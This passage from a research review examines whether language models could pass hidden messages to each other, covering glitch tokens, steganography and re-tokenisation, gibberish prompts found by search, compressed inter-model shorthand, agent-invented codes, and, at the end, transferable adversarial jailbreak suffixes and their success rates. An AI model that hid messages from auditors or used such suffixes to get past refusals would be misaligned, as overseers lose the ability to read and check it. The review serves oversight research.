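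Newer vocabularies have the same problem. Willison (2025) describes DeepSeek models that mistook " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression. OpenAI extended GPT-4o's vocabulary to 201,088 tokens for gpt-oss, its open-weight models, so anyone can look for suspicious tokens in the open weights and try them on closed models. GPT-5 has the same basic vocabulary, and when asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people", preserving the rough meaning but not the string. Again, the models don't all fail on the same tokens. GPT-5 correctly translated a Chinese token for an official lottery site in all four attempts, while the larger gpt-oss model got it wrong every time.

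Glitch token counts also differ between models in the same family. By Tang and colleagues' broad measure, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 22,026 glitch tokens and the 70-billion-parameter version has 15,878, although both use the same vocabulary. Land and Bartolo ran a stricter test on only the top 2% of candidate tokens and confirmed 556 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

### Why a shared defect is not a message

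If GPT-J and Phi-2 both fail on " SolidGoldMagikarp", the failures have a common cause in their shared vocabulary, and no information has passed from one model to the other. Similarly, two people who own the same misprinted dictionary can misspell the same word without ever having communicated.

Glitch replies contain some information about which model wrote them. In the social media thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), one contributor reported that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 very reliably repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", while text-davinci-002 reliably wrote "disperse". Land and Bartolo found that a closed model from Mistral couldn't repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Meta's Llama 2, which fitted other evidence that Mistral had built it from Llama 2. Like the repetition loops that differ between model families, these failures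 help identify the model but don't convey any of its knowledge.

A glitch token would also be a poor code word. In Land and Bartolo's test, a model gives a confirmed glitch token a probability below 1% even when the prompt makes it the obvious next token, so a sender trying to signal with one would almost always fail. There are exceptions, such as "Leilan", which text-davinci-003 wrote in half of its poems, but the text of the poems doesn't show whether the model produced the name as one token or several.

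### What happens to token boundaries when text moves between models

When one model's output goes to another as text, the receiver's tokenizer splits it into tokens again. Suppose a sender encodes "buy" as the single token " nobody" and "sell" as the two tokens " no" and "body". The sender's token record differs between the two, but the text is the same. The receiver's tokenizer turns that text into " nobody" every time, so the receiver gets the same input for both messages.

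The example of "nobody" comes from Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*. They measured how often such mismatches happen by accident. They had three models write 1,000 texts at each of several lengths, then converted the tokens to text and back. For Llama-2-7b, the tokens changed in 3.9% of the 25-token texts, 17.7% of the 100-token texts and 53.0% of the 400-token texts.

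These figures are about what we would expect if each token had a small, independent chance of causing a mismatch. If 82.3% of 100-token texts come back unchanged, then about 0.823⁴, or 46%, of texts four times as long should too, and 47% did. Qwen2.5-7b did worse at that length, with mismatches in 66.4% of its texts.

Accidental mismatches can also damage a message that the sender hides in its choice of words. To recover the message, the receiver must retrace the sender's token choices in order, and one wrong step can spoil everything after it. When Yan and Murawaki hid random 128-bit messages this way, the receiver got the message wrong about 5% to 10% of the time, depending on the model. They eliminated the errors by having both sides discard, at each step, any token that would change when converted to text and back. Re-splitting the text into tokens destroys information that exists only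 in the boundaries between tokens, but a sender that takes precautions can still hide information in the words.

If a developer passed token numbers instead of text from one model to another, the token boundaries would be preserved, but both models would normally need the same vocabulary. An auditor should then check the token numbers as well as the text, because two different token sequences can produce identical text.

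Re-splitting can also create a glitch token that the sender never wrote. A sender might spell out the string in ordinary tokens, which a receiver with the right vocabulary would join into one. A receiver with a different vocabulary would process the pieces separately. The joined token can disturb the receiver. When Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, models gave unsafe replies to 23.4% of them, compared with 6.1% when the glitch tokens in the same text were split into ordinary ones. But this change in behaviour comes from a fault in the receiver's own vocabulary, so the text doesn't have to contain any of the sender's knowledge.

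### Reading familiar text in unfamiliar pieces

Tang and colleagues made that comparison to test a repair for glitch tokens. They first tried deleting the merging rules that create the tokens. On two models this repaired 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens, but it broke 10% and 6% of the normal tokens, because some of the deleted rules also help form normal tokens such as "Infrastructure".

Their final method, GlitchPatch, replaces glitch tokens in the prompt without changing the tokenizer. For each glitch token, it searches for sequences of normal tokens that spell exactly the same text, tests the most promising ones on the model, and keeps the best one if it works well enough. When the glitch token later appears in a prompt, the software substitutes that sequence before the prompt reaches the model. Across ten models, this repaired 85% of the glitch tokens without damaging any normal ones.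 Three earlier methods, which all intervene inside the model, repaired averages of 25%, 58% and 71% in the same comparison.

The success of GlitchPatch shows that models can often read text in pieces that their tokenizer would never produce. Tang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some models tolerated such splits or even benefited from them. But the choice of pieces matters. When Tang and colleagues split every glitch token into single characters or bytes, they repaired only about half of them in the three models they tried. About 5% of the glitch tokens in one Qwen model couldn't be repaired, because no other sequence of normal tokens spells the same text.

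This tolerance suggests that a model reading another model's output won't attach much meaning to unusual token boundaries. If it reads " no" and "body" as "nobody", the split makes little difference to what it understands. A developer might be able to train the model to treat the two versions differently, but the model would also need to receive the original tokens.

### The test that nobody seems to have run

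No one appears to have published an experiment in which one model interprets another's glitch-token output and researchers score the interpretation against a known answer. Existing studies test how models respond to tokens supplied by a person or a program, and people have done most of the interpreting.

Such an experiment would take fairly little compute. Researchers could ask one model to repeat a few hundred glitch tokens, then show each reply to a second model along with ten candidate tokens, one of them correct. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. As a control, they could substitute a reply to a different token, to check whether the second model prefers some candidates regardless of the reply. The second model should have a different vocabulary, since a model with the same defect might misread the candidates.

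The second model would probably beat 10% on replies such as "JDL" for " davidjl", where some of the letters survive, and do no better than chance on " newcom". Even a high score would show only that the reply contained a damaged copy of the prompt. To test for a message, the researchers would have to give the first model a separate fact, keep the glitch token the same, and see whether the second model could work out the fact from the reply.

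## Gibberish found by search that several models understand

Unlike glitch-token output, gibberish from a search program has been tested by several teams to see how well other models read it. The researcher chooses the message, so there is a right answer to score against.

### What the search maximises

Normally a person writes the prompt and the model supplies the reply. The search fixes the reply and changes the prompt. If *a* is the reply the researcher wants and *q* is a candidate prompt, the program looks for the *q* that minimises

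−log P(*a* | *q*)

which is small when the model finds *a* likely after *q*. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token prompts, so the program can't try them all. It uses the model's gradient, a calculation of how small changes to the input would affect the score, to suggest promising single-token swaps. It then tests some of them, keeps the best and repeats. Most of the work below uses a version called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which also produces attack strings.

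The formula doesn't reward a prompt for making sense, and nearly all possible strings are gibberish. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, trace the gibberish to this omission. They add a second term, so that the program minimises

−log P(*a* | *q*) − log P(*q*)

and a prompt also scores well for being likely as language. The new term wasn't enough by itself. When the gradient search started from random tokens, it still returned gibberish. Their own method starts from a fluent question, written by a model that they trained to work backwards from answers, and edits it at random while favouring likely wording. For the answer "Roger Federer" it produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". A language model acting as judge picked this method's question as the most plausible of four in 329 of 371 cases.

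The gibberish comes partly from how people search, so it doesn't show that models prefer gibberish to English. But gibberish can be a very effective prompt, since the prompts found by plain search made the answers more likely than the real questions did.

### Evil twins

*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) looked for gibberish that gets the same replies as an ordinary prompt. The researchers had Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, write 100 replies to each original prompt, then searched for a string that made those replies as likely as possible. They called this string an evil twin.

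They measured similarity with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p*\* is the original prompt, *p* is the twin and *d* is a reply to the original, the divergence is the average over many replies of

log P(*d* | *p*\*) − log P(*d* | *p*)

The score is zero only if both prompts give every reply the same probability. The twin of "Describe the star formation process" starts with "Produ" and ends with "cation of stars efect", and scored 4.4. For comparison, the researchers showed GPT-4 the 100 replies and asked for a prompt that could have produced them. GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which scored 16.3. With natural logarithms, a typical reply to the original prompt was about 80 times less likely after the twin and about 12 million times less likely after GPT-4's question.

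These factors are large because small differences add up over every token of a reply. They also don't show that the twin expresses the meaning better, because the divergence increases with any change in wording. For example, asking what causes stars to form invites a differently worded answer than asking for a description of the process.

Many twins contain important words from the original prompt. The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" includes "aerate soil" and "ways", and the twin of a prompt about the word "eternity" includes "associations" and "eternity". This is probably because the most successful searches started from GPT-4's guess instead of arbitrary tokens.

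Melamed and colleagues then gave 100 of Vicuna's twins to 14 models, including Vicuna-7B, and had GPT-4 grade how well each reply answered the original prompt. The number of replies with the top grade ranged from 36 for Claude 3 Haiku to 75 for Gemini Pro, with 71 for Vicuna-7B. The twins worked about as well on Gemini Pro as on Vicuna, so they evidently don't just exploit a quirk of Vicuna but contain something that models in general can use. This could be mostly the surviving words, though. The researchers don't report how models reply to those words alone, such as "aerate soil ways", which would have tested this.

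### LM Babel and its fragility

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, set the stricter goal of making a model write a particular sentence word for word. Using Vicuna and Llama 2 chat models of two sizes, they searched for 20-token prompts that would produce each of 800 sentences, and called these prompts LM Babel. Vicuna-7B reproduced 66% of the sentences from Wikipedia and 35% of those from corporate emails, compared with 30% and 13% for the larger Llama 2 model.

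On average, only about two of a prompt's 20 tokens came from the target sentence, but others were related to it. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often included "wiki", which never appeared in the sentences. The prompt for a sentence describing Hennepin Avenue as a major street in Minneapolis, Minnesota, included "wiki", "hen", "Road" and "Minnesota". A person could guess from these that the subject was a road in Minnesota, and someone who knew the area might guess which road.

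The model seems to supply much of the target text from its own knowledge, so a Babel prompt is more like a hint than a full description. Vicuna-7B reproduced 91% of targets with up to ten tokens but less than 20% of those with more than 22. When Cherepanova and Zou used random tokens as the target, which a model's knowledge can't help it complete, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time.

The prompts were also fragile. Removing or replacing one token broke over 70% of the successful ones, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Removing the punctuation broke 97%, whereas most English sentences remain understandable without it. But the scoring exaggerates this fragility, because a reply with one wrong word counts as a failure even if the meaning is nearly right. For example, a prompt meant to produce a sentence about an album by the Russian pop group Glukoza produced one about an album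 with the same title by a different Russian band. Given another failed prompt, Llama 2 called it a cryptic message and offered an interpretation.

### Questions about invented facts

The most thorough test of whether models can read such strings comes from Shieh's group in Singapore. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for gibberish that models could turn back into the original sentence. If *S* is the sentence, *x* the candidate string, *M* a model and *t* an instruction such as "translate this into natural language", the program maximises the sum, over all the models and instructions, of

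log P<sub>*M*</sub>(*S* | *x*, *t*)

The search scored each string on two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, so a string that worked on only one would score badly. It started from the sentence's own words in random order, with exclamation marks inserted. Translating the finished strings recovered the exact original for 56% of the factual sentences and 66% of the arithmetic problems.

GPT-3.5 wrote the 100 factual sentences about companies and people that don't exist, such as "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative", with questions about what EcoGardens launched and which company launched the initiative. The arithmetic problems were 100 easy ones from GSM8K, a public collection of school word problems. In both cases only the background text became gibberish, and the question stayed in English. The control was the text the search started from, the shuffled words with exclamation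 marks.

| Reader | Facts: searched | Facts: shuffled | Facts: natural | Arithmetic: searched | Arithmetic: shuffled | Arithmetic: natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (used in search) | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Vicuna-7B (used in search) | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
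| Llama-3-70B | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Average of the five new readers | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

The five models that had no part in the search answered 80% of the factual questions correctly on the gibberish, compared with 54% on shuffled text. For arithmetic, they answered 54% correctly, compared with 27% on shuffled text. The search closed 59% of the gap between shuffled and natural text for facts, and 44% for arithmetic. This experiment meets most of the requirements for a good test of recovery.

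Duan and colleagues scored answers to the factual questions by looking for keywords, so a reader could get "Which company launched it?" right by picking out the only invented name. They added the arithmetic problems partly for this reason. Some readers may have seen those problems in training, since GSM8K is public, but that should also have helped them with the shuffled versions.

The advantage shrank from 27 points to 18 when Duan and colleagues presented the text first and asked the question in a second message. In that format, a nearly identical group of readers averaged 0.51 on searched arithmetic and 0.33 on shuffled arithmetic. Chat training isn't necessary for the effect. Versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B without it scored 0.38 and 0.42 on the searched arithmetic after eight worked examples in plain English, roughly half their scores on the natural text.

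Training can make models better at reading these strings. Duan and colleagues trained four models on gibberish maths problems, and the models then solved an average of 31.8% of new gibberish problems, compared with 20.6% after training on the plain versions. The researchers also replaced the instructions in 1,000 training examples with gibberish and left the answers in English. Llama-3-70B trained on these examples scored 0.748 on a broad collection of tests, against 0.760 with plain instructions and 0.627 with random tokens, so the gibberish kept most of the benefit of plain instructions.

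### How much of the seastar sentence survives

One of the arithmetic problems begins "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." The searched version looks like a damaged computer file, with "algebra", "dinner", "WriteStatus" and "Toggle" among stray brackets and dollar signs. But it contains all twelve of the sentence's distinct words and numbers, in this order:

each, and, 7, seastar, collected, one, 5, 14, starfish, with, Carly, arms

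Only the second "with" and the second "arms" are missing. Duan and colleagues call such strings incomprehensible to people but report no test with human readers. A patient person could probably pick out the same words.

The string doesn't clearly preserve which number belongs to which animal. The correct total number of arms is 7 × 5 + 14 = 49, but swapping the two arm counts gives 7 × 14 + 5 = 103. In the string, "one" comes just before "5", which if anything suggests the wrong pairing. A reader could still get 49 from outside knowledge that starfish usually have five arms. A good follow-up would be to swap the counts in the original sentence, run the search again and see whether readers now answer 103.

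Some strings contain translations as well as words kept from the original sentence. The string for the EcoGardens sentence keeps "EcoGardens", "launched" and "initiative", but has the French "nouvelles" for "new" and the German "packstoff", meaning packaging material. These translations resemble Millière's hybrid words for DALL-E 2, in that someone who knows the languages could read them.

Duan and colleagues tried to show that keywords alone can't explain their results, but their comparison isn't fair. They kept only the 70% of tokens in the plain sentences that most influenced a model, and gave these shortened sentences to four readers. The readers scored between 0.12 and 0.25 on the arithmetic problems, compared with 0.41 to 0.75 on the searched strings. In the seastar example, though, the shortened sentence leaves out the number 14, so nobody could work out the answer.

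The shuffled control is better because it keeps every word. It suggests that on arithmetic, the words in random order are enough for a score of about 0.27, and that the search adds about as much again. This gain could come from a more helpful word order, from translations or from tokens that look like junk. Keeping only the original words from the searched strings, in the same order, would help to separate these explanations. Duan and colleagues tried the reverse, starting without the original words and barring the search from using them. They report much worse performance but give no figures. Most of the meaning in their strings therefore seems to depend on words that a person can also see.

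### Filtering noise or using a separate route

Duan and colleagues argue that models filter out the irrelevant tokens and work out how the remaining words fit together. When they removed tokens one at a time, removing those from the original sentence usually changed the model's internal state more than removing the others. They also found that the internal states for the gibberish and natural versions became more similar as they added the question. This second result is weaker evidence, since adding the same words to two texts should make them more similar anyway.

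Some models can also repair badly damaged text. In *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), GPT-4 removed about 96% of the errors from sentences in which every word had its letters scrambled. GPT-3.5 Turbo removed 73% and Falcon-180B only 13%. A model with this ability could make sense of the seastar string without a private language.

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) proposed instead that models process such text by a distinct internal route. It studied two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, on tasks such as naming the continent a place belongs to. For this task, the search found the prompt "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", which goes between the place name and the answer. Across all the tasks, OPT-1.3b averaged 46% accuracy with prompts found by search, compared with 29% with prompts written by people.

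The researchers also measured how far different prompts activated the same units inside the model, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 between prompts of different types. The units most typical of the machine-made prompts also tended to respond to code, punctuation and unusual characters. Token prompts found by search almost never worked in an untrained copy of the network, so their effect must be a by-product of training.

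This shows that the model's internal activity differs, but not that the difference makes the gibberish work. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) tested that in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*. They found that in 17 models, a simple classifier could distinguish prompts found by search from natural ones using a few internal features. They then set those features to zero. If the gibberish relied on a separate mechanism, this should have weakened its effect much more than the effect of natural prompts, but in most layers it weakened both about equally. The model's predictions for the two kinds of prompt also became similar again in the last few layers.

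Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni later moved closer to the filtering account in *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024). They searched for ten-token prompts that made a model write a particular continuation. In Pythia-6.9B, they could shorten 73% of the prompts without changing the output. Some of the remaining tokens were keywords, and others were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace. The last token mattered most and usually led naturally into the continuation. Changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" in one prompt changed the output from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada", so the model used at least some of the words for their ordinary meaning.

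Models also seem to need only part of a prompt written in ordinary English. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in ordinary prompts without changing the continuation. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports that pruning ordinary worked examples until they no longer read as language gave results as good as those from earlier search methods.

The filtering account doesn't easily explain why some tokens that look like noise matter. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens in evil twins with a marker for an unknown word, the replies usually changed more than when they did this to natural prompts. Removing the punctuation from LM Babel prompts nearly always stopped them from working. A prompt may need a filler token but not a particular one, which would explain why other ordinary tokens can often replace a filler but an unknown-word marker can't.

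The two accounts may also fit different strings. Duan and colleagues started from the words of the sentence, and filtering explains most of what readers recovered from the result. Cherepanova and Zou started from a row of exclamation marks and required an exact reply, which makes the search more likely to exploit peculiarities of one model. Duan and colleagues' strings are better evidence that several models can understand the same gibberish, but they are also the ones in which most of the message is still visible.

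### An optimiser wrote these strings

No model emitted this gibberish, so the experiments are evidence that models can recover meaning from such strings, but not that models emit them. They also don't show that the strings depend on what a sending model knew, because the strings varied with the message the researcher chose.

A model would also be very unlikely to produce such strings in ordinary generation, because it mostly picks tokens to which it assigns high probability. Kervadec and colleagues measured an average perplexity of about 30,000 for the searched prompts in OPT-1.3b, compared with 400 for human-written prompts. Cherepanova and Zou found that Llama 2 assigned LM Babel as low a probability as random tokens. Training could in principle make a model more likely to write such strings, and a model that can run code could run a search program to find them, but these studies tested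 neither.

Kervadec and colleagues suggest that models might communicate more efficiently in unnatural text than in English, and warn that developers who want to understand these exchanges should keep models from using such text. The warning is sensible, but the strings found by search are little evidence of this efficiency. The seastar string is much longer than the sentence it replaces, and Rakotonirina and colleagues used ten tokens to produce continuations that averaged about eight.

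## Compressed text that one model writes and another reads

Models can also write dense, barely readable text when asked, without a search program. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress documents for another model instead of a person, and named the result BabelTele. This is closer to communication between models than the searched strings were, because one model writes the text and another answers questions from it.

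### Writing for another model

Zhu and colleagues told the writer to choose the most compact word from any human language, replace phrases with emoji or mathematical symbols, keep every detail, and make the result clear to any language model without a codebook. They didn't train the models for this or give the writer the questions that the reader would have to answer.

One of their examples is a Chinese court judgment about a delayed title certificate for a flat. The compressed version includes the fragment "paid Δ1 120k借用资质(borrow qual)". An earlier line defines Δ1 as the property developer, and the Chinese phrase means "borrow qualifications". The fragment means that the other defendants paid the developer 120,000 yuan to do business under its name. American lawyers commonly write Δ for a defendant and π for a plaintiff, and the compressed judgment uses both. A reader needs some Chinese,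 some English and some legal shorthand to follow the fragment, but no private code. The fragment could also be shorter, since it gives the same phrase in two languages.

BabelTele's main result is that it kept 99.5% of "semantic fidelity" at 27.9% of the original length. Semantic fidelity means accuracy on questions about the text when using the compressed version, as a share of the accuracy when using the original, so it measures only the details that the questions cover. The 99.5% figure is also close to a best case, since it matches the highest score in the cross-model test described below, where the worst pair of writer and reader kept only 74%.

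Plain English summaries can do nearly as well as BabelTele at about the same length. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 64.8% of questions correctly from the original conversations, using about 2,820 tokens per question. It scored 62.5% with BabelTele, using 1,382 tokens, and 61.1% with ordinary summaries, using 1,366. Zhu and colleagues found that BabelTele had a larger advantage over summaries when they compressed long documents more heavily, especially records of council meetings.

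### People lost accuracy and Gemini kept it

Zhu and colleagues compared how well people and a model read compressed text. They had Gemini compress ten long passages from QuALITY, a public collection of four-option reading questions. Paid university students and Gemini then answered three questions per passage, using either the original or the compressed version. The students were less accurate on the compressed text and rated it as harder, while Gemini's accuracy stayed high.

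This is the human comparison that was missing for the searched strings and for Gemma's "lack". It is small, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how many students took part or which languages they could read. A student who knew no Chinese would be at a disadvantage because of the language, not because they were human.

Two automatic measures also separate BabelTele from ordinary prose. The Dale–Chall score is higher for English text with longer sentences and more words outside a list of familiar ones. It averaged 10.3 for the originals, 13.5 for ordinary summaries and 16.7 for BabelTele. The share of difficult words was 36%, 56% and 80%, respectively. The formula wasn't designed for mixed languages, and it counts an abbreviation as difficult even if the reader uses it every day.

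Perplexity rose much more sharply. Under eight models, BabelTele's perplexity was 14 to 22 times that of the originals, while that of the summaries stayed close to the originals. For Llama-3-8B, the averages were 9.6 for the originals, 11.3 for the summaries and 177 for BabelTele. Some increase is unavoidable, because a text that conveys the same content in a quarter of the tokens must be less predictable at each token. BabelTele is still far more predictable than the searched prompts, for which Kervadec and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 30,000 in a small model, although different models and text lengths make that comparison rough. The models that scored BabelTele also weren't given the request to compress, which would have made the text much more predictable and is how a model can write it without a search program.

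### The writer matters more than a shared family

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a model reads its own BabelTele compressions best, as it should if BabelTele were a private shorthand. Six models compressed the passages behind 214 QuALITY questions, and each model then answered the questions from every version. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with averages added in the last row.

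| Reader | Original | DeepSeek wrote | Gemini wrote | GPT-5.4 wrote | Claude wrote | Qwen wrote | Kimi wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.4 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 79.4 | 69.6 |
| Gemini | 97.2 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 85.5 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 90.7 | 75.7 | 70.6 |
| Claude | 94.9 | 84.6 | 84.1 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 80.8 | 76.6 |
| Qwen | 94.4 | 77.6 | 83.6 | 92.5 | 86.9 | 74.3 | 70.1 |
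| Kimi | 93.0 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 72.0 | 68.7 |
| Average | 94.7 | 82.0 | 83.6 | 92.1 | 90.9 | 78.0 | 72.1 |

DeepSeek scored 94.4 on the originals, 90.2 on GPT-5.4's compressions, 78.5 on its own and 69.6 on Kimi's. It therefore read GPT-5.4's compressions much better than its own. Kimi also did worst on the compressions it had written itself.

Average scores in the table range over 20 points depending on the writer, from 72.1 with Kimi to 92.1 with GPT-5.4. They range over less than 8 points depending on the reader, from 79.9 with Kimi to 87.6 with Gemini. With 214 questions, a gap of two or three points could easily be chance, but a 20-point gap could not.

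A simple calculation can check for private dialects. For each of the six cases in which a model read its own text, the expected score without any special advantage is

reader's average + writer's average − overall average

The actual scores were about 0.3 points *below* this on average. Models therefore had no detectable advantage in reading their own shorthand.

This is likely because a reader can't recover what the writer left out. On another set of long documents, GPT-5.4 cut the text by about 75%, the least of any model, while Gemini cut it by more than 95% and the rest by 80% to 90%. If the models behaved similarly on QuALITY, GPT-5.4's compressions may have worked best partly because they were longest. Length can't be the whole explanation, since readers did better with Gemini's compressions than with Kimi's. Comparing compressions of equal length would rank the writers more fairly.

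The readers also used more reasoning tokens on the worse texts. DeepSeek averaged 473 per question on the originals, 773 on GPT-5.4's compressions and 2,493 on Kimi's. This extra reasoning offsets some of the tokens that compression saves, unless many questions share the same document and the saving on input is large.

The same pattern appears with readable text. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), small models summarised documents in ordinary language for larger models, which then answered questions. On medical records, enlarging the writer from about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters improved accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the reader from 70 billion to 405 billion improved it by at most 12%. The comparison is uneven because the readers were already large. But a third of the faulty summaries contained no answer and another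 30% left out necessary details, and a better reader could do little about either problem.

A reader model's size doesn't explain much about how well it reads BabelTele. When Zhu and colleagues gave Gemini's compressions to five Qwen models, accuracy fell by 11 to 15 points for each, and the largest open model lost more accuracy than a model with 27 billion parameters.

### What readers could answer without the text

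Zhu and colleagues don't report how well the models do when given only the questions. Random guessing would get 25% of four-option questions right, but a model may do much better by ruling out implausible options. It may also have memorized the passages, which have been public for years.

If DeepSeek could answer 50% of the questions without any text, the originals would add 44.4 points. GPT-5.4's compressions would preserve 40.2 of those points, or 91%, and Kimi's only 19.6, or 44%. By Zhu and colleagues' measure, which doesn't correct for guessing, the figures are 96% and 74%. A control with only the questions, and no text, might therefore barely change the best result but make the worst look much weaker. It would also help in comparing Gemini with the students, because Gemini may already know passages that the students had never seen.

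However, guessing can't explain the differences between writers. DeepSeek answered the same questions each time, so the text must be why it scored 20 points higher with GPT-5.4's compressions than with Kimi's. The table is good evidence that readers decode the text, even though the control is missing. Shuffling the compressed text would show whether readers use the arrows and word order or mainly pick out names and keywords.

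Another experiment did include a control for symbols that only look meaningful. In *Semantic Compression of LLM Instructions via Symbolic Metalanguages*, Van Gassen (2026) rewrote English instructions in mathematical notation without explaining the symbols. For example, "∈(mammal) ∩ ¬(bird)" asks for mammals that are not birds. This cut the number of space-separated pieces in the instructions by 62% to 81%. The control replaced the operators with symbols with no relevant meaning, such as ⊙ and ⊗.

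No model's output from the control instructions matched its output from the English ones. With the real symbols, Gemini 2.5 Flash's outputs matched on 75% of list-selection tasks, and a small Qwen model's matched on 62% of information-extraction tasks. Most other combinations of model and task were below 10%. Exact matching is a strict test, though. Kimi K2 matched on only 8% of the selection tasks, yet it answered 100% of them correctly with symbols and 91% with English, so most of its mismatches must have been harmless differences in form. Even so, the uneven results suggest that using familiar symbols doesn't guarantee that models will understand them reliably.

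### Codes that agents work out together

BabelTele is supposed to be clear on first reading. Agents that work together repeatedly can instead agree on codes that an outsider has to learn. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) built a game in which one agent sees the symptoms of a fictional alien and another has the instructions for treating it. The treatments change each round, so the agents can't just memorise them. In one version, the agents have only 150 characters for messages in each round, but they can discuss their methods freely between some rounds.

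Under these conditions, GPT-5.4 agents came to write "@L12gA" for a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces, lasting 12 seconds and starting from the left. A successful pair of Claude Opus 4.7 agents wrote "TONE6lg12 bell-ring" for the same treatment. Average perplexity under GPT-2 was about 1,700, compared with 320 when agents had 2,000 characters and no discussions. (Both figures are high partly because the messages are so short.)

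The codes conveyed real information, since the agents could succeed only by communicating the symptoms and treatments. The agents succeeded in 92% of rounds with 2,000 characters, but they usually failed with 150 and almost always failed without discussions. The best Opus pair succeeded in 80% of rounds and the best GPT-5.4 pair in 33%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen up to ten earlier rounds but none of the discussions. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen, and often asked about unfamiliar codes, with messages such as "P7?". Some codes were much easier to learn than others. One GPT-5.4 team succeeded in 85% of rounds with its original members and 97% with a newcomer, while an Opus team dropped from 94% to 55%. Llama-3.3-70B never developed a code of its own, but it could partly learn one from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

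In *When LLMs Develop Languages* (Pei, Huang and Wang, 2026), models invented compact notations for their own reasoning. The researchers kept the notations that gave correct answers in few tokens and had the models refine them over several generations. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 86.8% with an average of 257 generated tokens, compared with 87.2% and 878 tokens for ordinary reasoning. The prompt includes a description of the notation, 500 to 2,000 tokens long, so the reader doesn't have to guess it.

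Here both Qwen3 models did better with their own notations. Qwen3-8B's score on difficult science questions fell from 47.7% to 42.1% when it used notations from the smaller Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 45.1% to 43.5% in the reverse swap. Pei and colleagues suggest a "dialect mismatch". The larger drop could instead mean that the smaller model designs worse notations, and both models also wrote less after the swap, which may have lowered their accuracy. Any differences in dialect seem to be mild, since notations from Qwen3-8B also worked for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 42.7% with them and 41.3% with ordinary reasoning.

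### Why this is not yet a hidden channel

BabelTele satisfies two of the four conditions for a hidden channel. The text depends on a document the writer has seen, and other models recover much of the document's content. But the models wrote the text because the researchers asked for it, so it doesn't meet the emission condition. The agents in the alien game come closer, since they worked out their codes under a character limit, but they had a place to agree on the codes and no reason to hide them.

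Compressed text also fails as concealment. Anyone who opens a BabelTele document can see that it isn't ordinary prose, and a perplexity check would flag it. The shorthand relies on public conventions that models from six developers can interpret, so an auditor could ask another model to expand it. The auditor would need to check the expansion against the original document, because a model can fill gaps with plausible inventions. For the agents' codes, the auditor would also want the records of the agents' discussions, which amount to a codebook.

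If developers adopt such shorthand to save money, people will no longer be able to check messages between agents just by reading them. A model that can choose freely among languages, symbols and abbreviations can also express the same thing in many ways, and its choices could carry a second message, which none of these experiments tested for.

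## Adversarial suffixes that work on more than one model

The search program that produced evil twins and LM Babel can also look for adversarial suffixes. These are strings, usually gibberish, that someone adds to the end of a plain-English request to make a model more likely to comply when its developers trained it to refuse. Some suffixes work on models that the search never used, which looks like evidence that models share a hidden way of reading gibberish.

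### The 2023 result

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chat models, to search for suffixes. They then tested the suffixes on commercial models without access to those models' weights. The table gives the percentage of 388 harmful requests that each model tried to fulfil.

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
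|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Suffix found on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix found on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
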